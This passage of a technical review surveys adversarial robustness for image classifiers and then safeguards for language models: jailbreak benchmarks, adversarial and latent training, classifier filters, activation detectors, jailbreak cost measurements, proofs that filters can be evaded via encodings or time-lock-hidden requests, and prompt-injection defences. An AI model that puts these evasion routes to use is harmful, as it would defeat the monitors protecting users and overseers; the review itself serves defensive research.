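Robust pretraining can also improve accuracy on *clean* images of a new task, which is often what "transfer" refers to in papers. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, trained a ResNet-18 on a tenth of ImageNet and then retrained its last layer on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 73.0% after ordinary pretraining and 82.8% after adversarial pretraining. When pretraining also used the other nine tenths of ImageNet with pseudo-labels, the figures were 78.8% and 87.8%.

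The explanation uses a linear model with $T$ source tasks. In task $t$, an input is $x=y\mu_t+\text{noise}$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The vectors $\mu_t$ have $p$ entries but all lie in one subspace of much lower dimension, as does the new task's vector. The learner finds a weight vector $\beta_t$ for each source task and estimates the subspace from the vectors $\beta_t$.

Write $\hat\mu_t$ for the average of $yx$ over the examples of task $t$. Ordinary training maximises $\langle\beta_t,\hat\mu_t\rangle$ over vectors of length at most 1, so $\beta_t$ points along $\hat\mu_t$ even when that is mostly noise. An $\ell_2$ attacker of radius $\varepsilon$ changes the objective to

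$$\langle\beta_t,\hat\mu_t\rangle-\varepsilon\lVert\beta_t\rVert_2 .$$

If $\hat\mu_t$ is longer than $\varepsilon$, the solution stays the same, and if it is shorter, the solution becomes $\beta_t=0$. Adversarial training thus drops the tasks with weak signals, and the learner estimates the subspace from the strong ones. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker has a similar effect on single features, since any entry of $\hat\mu_t$ smaller than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value gets a weight of zero. Suppose each task has $n$ examples and only about $s$ of the $p$ features matter in each. One part of the error in estimating the subspace then shrinks from the order of $\sqrt{p/(nT)}$ to $s/\sqrt{nT}$, up to a logarithmic factor. With $p=10{,}000$ and $s=20$, that is a fivefold reduction if the logarithmic factor is ignored.

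Deng and colleagues' analysis shows no such advantage for adversarial training when all the tasks are equally hard and most features matter. The theorems also bound only the loss on clean target inputs, so they do not establish whether the new classifier resists attacks.

The effect on clean accuracy isn't universal either. In the experiments of Shafahi and colleagues, the robust ImageNet network had lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the ordinary one, 88.3% compared with 90.5%. They trained against much larger changes than Deng and colleagues, whose figures above are for an $\ell_2$ radius of 1. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 5/255 on an ImageNet picture allows an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 7.6. Training against changes that large may remove features that the new task needs.

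Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of transfer. Suppose that all natural images, in both domains, lie on a thin surface within the space of possible inputs. Clean accuracy depends only on what the network does on that surface. Robustness also depends on what the network does near the surface, because an attacker can move inputs off it. Clean accuracy and robustness can therefore change independently.

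They attribute the benefit to regularisation, meaning any restriction on the feature extractors that training can choose from. Let $L_S(h)$ and $L_T(h)$ be the lowest losses that any allowed top layer can reach on the source and the target with features $h$. If the source top layer is the best one for its features, then for every $h$ in the class $\mathcal H$,

$$L_T(h)-L_S(h)\;\le\;\max_{h'\in\mathcal H}\big|L_S(h')-L_T(h')\big| .$$

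A smaller class can only lower the right-hand side. However, the inequality holds almost by definition, and computing its right-hand side requires target labels. The inequality also bounds a difference, which can be small because the source loss is high.

The same issue affects the experiments. Xu and colleagues varied how strongly they regularised a ResNet-18, and in some of these tests robustness and transfer had a correlation of about $-0.9$. But they measured transfer as target accuracy minus source accuracy, relative to an ordinary network. If regularisation lowers source accuracy by ten points and leaves target accuracy unchanged, this measure improves by ten points. They report that regularisation also raised absolute target accuracy in some cases, which is better evidence that it helps transfer. Shafahi and colleagues asked a different question, whether the new classifier withstands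 attacks, so these results don't contradict theirs.

### Unseen domains

*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) measures robustness on new domains with the same classes, without the labelled target images that transfer to a new task requires at least some of. For each dataset, Alhamoud and colleagues trained on all domains but one, tested on the one left out, and averaged the results over every choice of left-out domain. All networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. Half the training loss came from clean images and half from images perturbed by PGD within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, and the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack, calculated as the ratio of the average accuracies.

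| Dataset | Source: clean, attacked | Source: share surviving | Unseen: clean, attacked | Unseen: share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8%, 76.0% | 82% | 75.3%, 56.7% | 75% |
| OfficeHome | 72.0%, 52.3% | 73% | 52.2%, 34.0% | 65% |
| VLCS | 79.7%, 58.8% | 74% | 69.2%, 47.1% | 68% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6%, 52.9% | 74% | 27.5%, 4.0% | 14% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.3%, 83.3% | 87% | 91.4%, 61.0% | 67% |

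VLCS combines four older collections of photographs. On the first three datasets, the network loses robust accuracy mainly because it misclassifies more clean images. The share of correctly classified images that survive attack falls by only six to eight points, which fits the idea that stable features stay stable on drawings and cartoons. On TerraIncognita, which contains pictures from wildlife cameras at different locations, almost none survive. Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises to unseen domains, but their TerraIncognita results show that it can also almost disappear.

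Camelyon17 consists of tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. On images from an unseen hospital, clean accuracy fell by only four points but robust accuracy fell by 22, so testing only on clean images would have missed most of the problem. If half the images contain a tumour, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% under any attack, and a robust accuracy of 61% is only 11 points higher.

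TRADES gave higher robust accuracy than the PGD method on every source, and also in every unseen domain. On PACS, its robust accuracy in unseen domains was 58.0%, well below the 72.6% that the best method in DomainRobust reached at the same radius with unlabelled images from the target domain. Robust training also lowered clean accuracy in the unseen domains, from 80.2% to 75.3% on PACS, whereas Deng and colleagues found a gain. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that the gain depends on being able to retrain on the target.

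They also certified PACS networks with randomized smoothing, against pixel changes and against deformations such as rotation and scaling. The ResNet-50's average certified radius for pixel changes was only about 6% smaller in unseen domains. A vision transformer had larger certified radii than the ResNet in those domains. Certified accuracy against pixel changes fell four times as much in the unseen hospital as it did on PACS.

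Alhamoud and colleagues found that, among the four PACS domains, certified robustness carried over best to photographs, even though these were the least visually similar to the other three. They measured similarity with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two image collections in the feature space of a standard network. Against shifts in position, the average certified radius was even slightly larger on the unseen photographs than on the training domains.

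A likely explanation is that the networks had already learned from photographs during ImageNet pretraining. FID doesn't account for this earlier training, because it compares the target only with the art, cartoons and sketches used in the last stage. The experiment shows that a small distance is no evidence of safety, though four domains are too few to show that similarity never matters.

### A straight line through 706 networks

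OODRobustBench tests 706 networks, 187 from published work and the rest trained by Li and colleagues. It covers 23 data shifts: 15 corruptions, four alternative image collections for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. It also tests each network against six unseen attacks on the original test images. The table gives the average loss of robust accuracy in percentage points. Its last two columns contain a forecast explained below.

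| Networks trained on | Loss under data shift | Loss under unseen attacks | Predicted ceiling, data shift | Predicted ceiling, unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 18 | 18 | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 | 42 | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 27 | 22 | 43% | 52% |

The averages hide large differences. For $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 networks, fog cost 30 points and a collection of artistic renderings cost 38.

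For most data shifts, robust accuracy on the shifted data rises almost linearly with robust accuracy on the original test, and a straight line explains more than 90% of the variance ($R^2 > 0.9$). Researchers had found the same pattern for the clean accuracy of ordinary networks, but the OODRobustBench website argues that this gave no reason to expect it for robustness, because accuracy and robustness usually trade off.

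The line can be used to forecast how a better network would do on shifted data. On CIFAR-10, the large network from Wang and colleagues is 27 points ahead of the small one from Wong, Rice and Kolter on the original test and 19 points ahead on shifted data. Each extra point on the original test therefore goes with about 0.7 points on shifted data, and extending the line to 100% on the original test gives about 65% on shifted data. Li and colleagues did the same with a regression over all their CIFAR-10 networks and got 66%.

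If the trend continued, a network that withstood every attack on the original ImageNet test set would still classify only 43% of shifted images correctly under attack, which is the predicted ceiling. For fog, ten extra points of robust accuracy on the original test set bring only about one extra point on the foggy images. Part of the gap arises because some of the shifted test sets are hard even for undefended networks, but the slopes and ceilings are much lower for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy.

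The lines are less reliable for unseen attacks. Robustness in one $\ell_p$ ball predicts robustness in a larger ball or one of another shape fairly well, with $R^2$ above 0.7. It also predicts robustness to recolouring. But among $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 networks, $R^2$ is close to zero for StAdv, which bends the image, and for LPA, one of the two attacks based on perceptual similarity, so progress on the $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard is almost no guide to how well a network resists these two.

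Some networks are far from the trend line. One trained with a method called HAT lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and dropped from 22nd place on the original test to 57th overall. Another, trained with hypersphere embedding, which fixes the lengths of the feature and weight vectors, rose from 70th to 3rd because it kept 46.2% accuracy against the unseen attacks. Variation regularisation also did better than the trend under both kinds of shift. The benchmark runs fixed attacks, so some of the networks that beat the trend may only make adversarial examples harder for those attacks to find. Ruling this out would require an adaptive attack.

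Methods designed for new domains did not provide adversarial robustness by themselves. CARD-Deck, then the leading method on RobustBench's leaderboard for corrupted images, had 83.5% clean accuracy on the shifted data but 0.5% robust accuracy.

### Attacks kept out of training

Whether robustness to unseen attacks rises with robustness to known ones also depends on which networks are in the sample. Daniel Kang of Stanford, Yi Sun of Columbia and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI built the ImageNet-UA benchmark, which tests networks on six attacks that defenders are asked not to train on: $\ell_1$ changes, elastic bending, changes to the JPEG encoding, fog, snow and striped Gabor noise. The attacker optimises the fog pattern, which does far more damage than the random fog used in corruption tests.

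For each attack, the score adds up a network's accuracy at six strengths and divides it by the best total that adversarial training against that same attack achieved. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as specialised ones. These are results for ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-100 against $\ell_\infty$ changes:

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Score against $\ell_\infty$ | Average score, six held-out attacks |
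|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a training radius of 4/255, the network's scores against the attack it trains on and against other attacks rise together. Between 8/255 and 16/255, the first score keeps rising but the second falls. Training on $\ell_2$ changes did better, with a held-out score of up to 50.7, about half of what specialised networks reach. Li and colleagues' regressions would not show a decline at larger radii, because they pool networks trained mainly at one standard radius per group.

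### Why the trend is a forecast

A bound such as the one from Nern and colleagues holds for every network that meets its assumptions, whereas a regression describes only the networks in its sample. The regression's error margins would carry over to a new network if that network were a random draw from the same population, but researchers design new defences to differ from old ones. For example, the HAT network's loss under noise was five times the average, and its score on the original test gave no indication of this.

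The predicted ceilings also extend the lines well beyond the data, since the best CIFAR-10 network in the benchmark has a robust accuracy of about 71% and the ceilings are predicted for 100%. When Li and colleagues removed the weaker networks, the correlations that were already low, such as those for fog and noise, became weaker still. The networks that depart from these lines are thus mostly the stronger ones, and the forecast depends most on the line holding for those. The 43% figure is therefore an estimate of what the methods in the sample would reach if they didn't change, rather than a limit on what is possible.

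Each line also applies to only one shift, and fitting it requires labelled images from that shift. Li and colleagues found a way to partly avoid the need for labels. For two CIFAR-10 shifts, the rate at which pairs of networks agree on attacked images also follows a line ($R^2$ of 0.99 and 0.95), and measuring agreement requires no labels. This could help a defender forecast robustness in a new hospital or on a new camera. It helps much less against an attacker, who can try several kinds of alteration and use whichever one the trend fails to predict.

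## Safeguards for language models

Bounds and certificates for images start from a set of attacks that all keep the original image's label. Text has no obvious set of this kind, because changing one word can turn a harmless question into a harmful one, and two prompts with no words in common can express the same request. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the ball also loses its purpose for language models. The right answer for an image depends on the image, so researchers had to restrict attackers to a ball around it to stop them from simply swapping a cat for a dog. A language model should not help build a weapon whatever the prompt is, so the attacker may use any text.

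If the attack set of a harmful request contains every possible prompt, a single prompt that gets the model to help makes the worst-case loss on that request 1. Adversarial risk is then probably close to 100% for every current model, so it can't be used to tell strong safeguards from weak ones. The variation bound of Dai and colleagues formally allows such an attack set, but it is useless when the attacker can move the features anywhere that text can move them. Evaluators instead measure how many attacks from a fixed collection succeed, or how much time or money a successful attack takes.

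Deciding whether an attack has succeeded also requires judgement. Researchers usually ask another language model to decide whether a response is harmful. According to Rando and colleagues, many of these judges count any response that isn't a refusal as harmful, even when it is harmless. A defence whose output filter resembles the judge can also score almost perfectly, because both miss the same harmful responses. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) cites evidence that judges are often only slightly better than random guessing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a set of filters from Anthropic, uses a stricter test, in which an attack succeeds only if the response covers a minimum number of the topics listed for that question. The human testers in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) were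 also unsure how to count a prompt that works only some of the time, or a response that is only partly harmful.

### Training on attacks

The closest equivalent of adversarial training for images is to search for prompts that defeat the model and train it to refuse them. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, did this with adversarial suffixes, added to the end of harmful requests. Training minimises

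$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[-\log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid\text{request}+\text{suffix})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E\big[-\log p_\theta(\text{answer}\mid\text{ordinary instruction})\big].$$

The second term keeps the model useful, since a model could minimise the first by refusing everything.

Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take longer to find. Training Vicuna-7B took 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes and 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes. Fu and colleagues argue that a defender can save this time, because training on suffixes of length order $\sqrt M$ is enough to protect against suffixes of length order $M$.

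Their theorem concerns a much simpler network, with one layer of attention and no non-linearity, that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains $N$ examples, each with $d$ features $x_i$ and an answer $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, followed by a new input $x_q$ whose answer the network must predict. The weights $w$ are different for every prompt. The attacker adds $M$ more examples just before $x_q$ and may move the features of each by up to $\varepsilon$ without changing its answer. Training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case error, because the error itself is too hard to analyse.

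The result is easiest to read when the features are independent and have variance 1. Define

$$S(M)=1+\frac{d+1}{N+M}+\varepsilon^2d\,\frac{M^2}{(N+M)^2}.$$

After training on attacks of length $M_{\text{train}}$, the network predicts the average of $y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$ over the examples, divided by $S(M_{\text{train}})$. Its error under attacks of length $M_{\text{test}}$, measured as half the squared difference from the right answer, is at most

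$$2d\left(1+\frac{S(M_{\text{test}})}{S(M_{\text{train}})^2}\right).$$

When the attack is strong and the suffix is not much longer than the original prompt, $S(M)$ grows roughly like $M^2$. The fraction then scales like $M_{\text{test}}^2/M_{\text{train}}^4$, so it stays constant if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows like $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$.

The bound stays constant, but it is so high that it guarantees very little. With 100 clean examples, 20 features, $\varepsilon^2=20$ and an attack with 100 altered examples, training on 10 altered examples (the square root of 100) gives a bound of 240. Training on 5 gives 951 and training on 20 gives 67. A network that ignores the prompt and always predicts zero has an error of only 10 under any attack. With $d$ features, that network's error is $d/2$, while the bound is never below $2d$. The formula for the prediction multiplies the average by 0.83 without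 adversarial training and by 0.22 after training on 10 altered examples. The adversarially trained network therefore withstands the attack largely by responding less to the examples in its prompt, including the correct ones.

In a real suffix attack, the attacker chooses tokens from a fixed vocabulary and wants a particular harmful answer, whereas the theorem's attacker shifts numbers continuously and wants any large error. Fu and colleagues connect the two by treating each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so that replacing a padding token with another token is a move of length $\sqrt2$. This connection is an analogy, and the theorem does not give a suffix length for training a real model, because the hidden constants could be large.

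They therefore tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens found by GCG search, then attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests. Training with 20 tokens lowered the success rate of suffix attacks by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with 120 tokens. When the attack also used GCG, its success rate correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ at more than 0.7 for every model. These results support the claim that training on short suffixes helps defend against long ones. They are weaker evidence for the square root, since many other formulas that rise with the test length and fall with the training length would also correlate with success.

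The relationship often disappeared under searches that the models had not trained on. For GCQ, another suffix search, the correlation was about 0.7 on three of the models but zero on Llama-3-8B. Two other searches almost never succeeded after training, so there was no pattern to find. Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks that use no suffix: PAIR, which rewords the request, and DeepInception, which places it in a fictional story. The table gives their success rates by length of training suffix.

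| Attack | Model | No training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR | Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception | Vicuna-7B | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception | Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some protection carries over to attacks of a different kind, and protection against DeepInception was complete. Training on longer suffixes did not further improve protection against PAIR, and about half of the PAIR attacks on Vicuna still worked. The theorem does not cover these attacks because it only compares different lengths of the same attack.

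Latent adversarial training avoids the search over text. It splits the model into $h$, the layers up to some point, and $g$, the rest, and looks for the change to the internal activations that does the most harm:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(g(h(x)+\delta),y\big),$$

where $x$ is a harmful request and $y$ is a refusal. Activations are continuous, so the trainer can use gradients as with images. If a new jailbreak changes the activations of the plain request by less than $\varepsilon$ at that layer, it lies inside the trained-for set, whatever words it uses. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports the improvement in its title. But nothing guarantees that real jailbreaks stay within such a ball. Rando and colleagues class this method, along with training on known attacks, external classifiers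 and random changes to the prompt, among defences whose security nobody can quantify formally.

### Classifiers written around a policy

A developer can also leave the model as it is and put filters around it. For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic wrote down which kinds of content to allow and block, had language models generate examples of both, and trained classifiers on them to screen prompts and responses. Such a filter can work on a new attack, because an output classifier may recognise instructions for making a nerve agent even if the trick that produced them is unfamiliar.

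An attacker can respond by getting the model to disguise its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) addresses this with a classifier that evaluates each response alongside the preceding conversation, since a strange-looking answer may make sense next to the request for it. To save computation, a lightweight classifier examines everything and a more computationally demanding one examines only what the first flags. The system also uses probes, which are small classifiers applied to the model's internal activations. The paper concludes that this gives robust protection against universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work across many harmful requests, with few enough false alarms for everyday use.

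In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a detector without any jailbreak examples, so every jailbreak in their tests was new to it. At each layer of the model, the detector finds the prompt's nearest neighbours in a collection of harmless prompts. It records how these neighbours' ranks change between layers, and flags the prompt if the pattern of changes is unlike those of harmless prompts. The idea is that a jailbreak looks like a harmful request in the early layers and moves towards harmless prompts later.

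The detector caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B with its threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. When Zhang and colleagues attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it works, it still caught 85% of jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B. Similar attacks on HiddenDetect, an earlier detector that also reads internal activations, both evaded detection and got a harmful answer 78% of the time on Llama-2 and 90% on Vicuna. The 85% is encouraging, but later attacks on image detectors often worked much better than the designers' own attacks.

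False alarms limit how such a detector can be used. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak. Out of 100,000 prompts, the detector catches 95 of the 100 jailbreaks and also flags about 5,000 harmless prompts, so around 98% of its alarms are false. A service could pass the flagged prompts to a slower check but could not reasonably refuse them all.

### Updating after an attack

*Rapid Response* (2024) assumes that some attacks will get through, and proposes blocking each new kind after seeing a few examples. A language model first generates many variations of those examples. In the most successful version, the defender then retrains an input classifier on the variations. This substantially reduced the success of further jailbreaks, both of the same kinds and of other kinds, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. The results depended heavily on how closely the generated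 variations resembled later attacks.

This is a practical version of the continual updating that Dai, Xiang and colleagues proposed for images. Nobody knows whether the mistake bound of Montasser and colleagues could apply here, because it requires that a classifier that is never wrong exists, and there may be none for language. The defender may also never learn of an attack, since someone who gets dangerous instructions in private has no reason to report it.

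Anthropic made an update of this kind in the summer of 2026, after a jailbreak of its Fable 5 model prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic already knew about this technique, so the figure doesn't measure protection against new attacks.

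### What a fixed test can show

If an evaluator draws 200 prompts at random from a large collection of attacks and none of them works, the success rate for the whole collection is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. This bound is useful for comparing two versions of a model or checking that an old weakness is gone. But attackers look for attacks outside the evaluator's collection, and try again when they fail. Even an attack that works only 1% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts.

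In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that most of 12 published defences failed more than 90% of the time under adaptive testing, although most had originally reported failure rates near zero. Image defences had also looked stronger in their original tests than they were, often because they masked the gradients that attacks relied on. For language models, automated searches for attacks are weak even without masking. They often fail against models with no defence, and people still find better attacks than programs do, according to both Rando and colleagues and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. Language models also have no equivalent of AutoAttack to serve as a minimum standard for testing.

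A test that uses only plain harmful requests shows even less. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, refused every direct request in several high-risk areas. Adversarial attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. One attack was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it still worked unchanged. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a survey with experiments on two small models, also found that refusing plain requests does not imply resistance to jailbreaks. How much a defence helped depended heavily on the model and the attack, and some defences slowed the model down or made it refuse harmless requests.

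Measuring how much effort an attack takes gives more information than recording only whether it succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. They found one for every system they had tested, but the times varied widely.

| Comparison | Less time | More time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
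| Same model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack ($R^2$ of about 0.1). Resistance depended instead on how much work the developer had put into the safeguards. Open-weight models are especially hard to protect because users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

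*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much it costs to find jailbreaks for four leading models. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models in July 2026, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Finding a jailbreak that worked in every area cost \$58 for Grok 4.5 and under \$300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with the same tools would cost more than \$14,000.

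These numbers depend on the attacker. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who puts in little effort, held some attacks back, and notes that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. Hours of work are hard to compare for similar reasons. The UK institute also tested Fable 5 before its release and warned, as quoted by SC Media, that the effort in this short test was "not a measure of the relative robustness" of the safeguards. As with image models, the measured time and cost are upper limits on the effort an attack needs, because someone else may find a quicker attack.

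### Other subjects and languages

The UK institute's experts took thirty times as long to break the same model's safeguards against biological misuse as those against another kind of misuse. This is partly because developers add separate monitors for particular subjects, and a monitor for biology doesn't detect fraud. Subjects with few harmless uses may also be easier to protect, since a filter can block more without hindering legitimate users. Computer security is harder to filter because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. In FAR.AI's tests, the cheapest attack on Grok 4.5 was in computer security and cost \$24.

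A good result in one subject is weak evidence about another, even when the model and the attack stay the same. Anthropic, for example, concentrates its additional safeguards where it expects the most serious misuse. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

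Languages cause a similar problem. A model learns many languages from its general training data, but its safety training may cover far fewer, so it can understand harmful requests in a language where it has barely learned to refuse them. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of mismatch as one of the two main weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. The filter may also cover fewer languages than the model. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or an encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not.

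There has been little testing of how well safeguards work across languages. Mia and colleagues list a restricted choice of languages among the common limits of jailbreak research, and AgentHarm, a standard test of whether models will carry out harmful tasks with tools, is only in English. A developer could label a random sample of conversations in each language, as with images from a new camera. This would show how well the filter handles current traffic in that language, but not how well it would handle an attacker who chose the language because the filter is weak in it.

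### Limits on filters

Two groups have proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter can be fully reliable. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) start from Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter that blocks all malicious software and allows all other software would have to decide whether any given program is malicious. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

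Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, that the user may know how to undo the code when the filter does not, and that an encoded forbidden text is as forbidden as the original. Suppose that a filter allows some text $p$ and forbids some text $q$. Some reversible code turns $q$ into $p$. A user who asked for the answer in that code and receives $p$ can recover $q$, so the filter must forbid $p$ as well. Since $p$ could be any allowed text, a filter that forbids even one text must forbid them all.

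The proof is correct, but it only rules out a filter that is never wrong, and most developers would settle for one that is rarely wrong. The code in the proof is also specific to one pair of texts, so a user who doesn't yet know $q$ cannot choose it. An ordinary cipher would usually turn $q$ into apparent nonsense. A filter could refuse such text, which would inconvenience some legitimate users, or examine the conversation in which the user asked for it, as the newer Constitutional Classifiers do. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually don't know which outputs a filter allows, and that models make mistakes when they apply codes.

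Glukhov and colleagues' third argument applies even without a code. A user may be able to get the harmless parts of something harmful in separate conversations and then combine them. A filter that checks each conversation separately can prevent this only by blocking those parts for everyone. They conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

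*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that a hidden request need not look like nonsense. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the standard example, the solver has to start with a number $r$ and square it $t$ times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. The puzzle's maker knows the prime factors of $n$ and can take a shortcut. With $r=2$, $n=77=7\times11$ and $t=10$, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker first computes the remainder of $2^{10}$ after division by $(7-1)(11-1)=60$, which is 4, and then $2^4=16$. When the primes are large, nobody knows a shortcut that works without the factors.

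Their main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a source of harmful prompts and a language model that obeys them, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The construction hides an encrypted request in the random word choices of an innocent-looking text, and the key is the solution to a puzzle. The model has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter does not.

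The theorem proves that such a model exists, but the proof uses one built to look for hidden requests. Nobody has shown that an ordinary model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. They cite the theft of over 60 million dollars from an Ethereum contract in 2016.

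A filter as powerful as the model would also avoid the theorem's limit, but Ball and colleagues answer that a developer who trusted such a filter could use it in place of the model. Running the powerful filter only on prompts flagged by a less powerful one would not help either, since the less powerful filter has no basis for flagging prompts that contain encoded requests. But the theorem covers only filters outside the model. In its construction, the model has to decode the request before acting on it, so a monitor with access to the model's internal state could in principle read the decoded request. This is a reason to prefer probes on activations, although the theorem doesn't establish that they work.

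Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on outputs, even when the filter has more computing time than the model. In this proof they also choose the measure of harm, which depends on a puzzle hidden in the output that the filter cannot solve. This measure fits harms that nobody can foresee from reading a text, such as the side effects of a complicated business plan. It fits less well when a text is dangerous because people can read and follow it, since a filter can read it too.

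### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Filters are also an uncertain defence against prompt injection, where the harmful instructions come from an outsider instead of the user. VentureBeat gives figures from the report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance, attackers would have succeeded within ten attempts in 86% of cases. So the chances must vary a lot, with nearly every attempt failing in some cases and an early attempt succeeding in others, which a single-attempt figure doesn't show.

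*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system that protects against prompt injection without trying to recognise attacks. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads untrusted material, for example to extract a date from an email, but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against fixed rules.

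Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed a related system at Microsoft, called FIDES. It labels each piece of data by how far the system trusts it and how confidential it is. Anything computed from untrusted data is untrusted too. A rule might allow untrusted text in the body of a message but not in the choice of recipient. Write $u$ for the untrusted text and $P(u)$ for the actions that the rules protect. The aim is that

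$$P(u)=P(u')\quad\text{for all texts }u\text{ and }u'.$$

The attack set here is every possible text, as it was for jailbreaks. That made the worst-case measure useless for jailbreaks, but the guarantee holds here because it applies to the software that controls the actions, and that software doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is. A new injection therefore has no more effect on the protected actions than any other text.

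Some useful tasks, however, need untrusted text to influence actions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay an emailed invoice. The account number comes from the email, so a rule against paying accounts taken from untrusted text blocks the payment even if the invoice is genuine. The assistant can ask the user to confirm the payment, but then the user has to spot any fraud. A request to "do whatever my landlord's email asks" is harder still, because nobody can write the plan before reading the email. Costa and colleagues sort tasks by how much they depend on untrusted data. FIDES can hide such data from the planning model, which lets it do a wider range of tasks securely on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection. It still cannot do some tasks securely.

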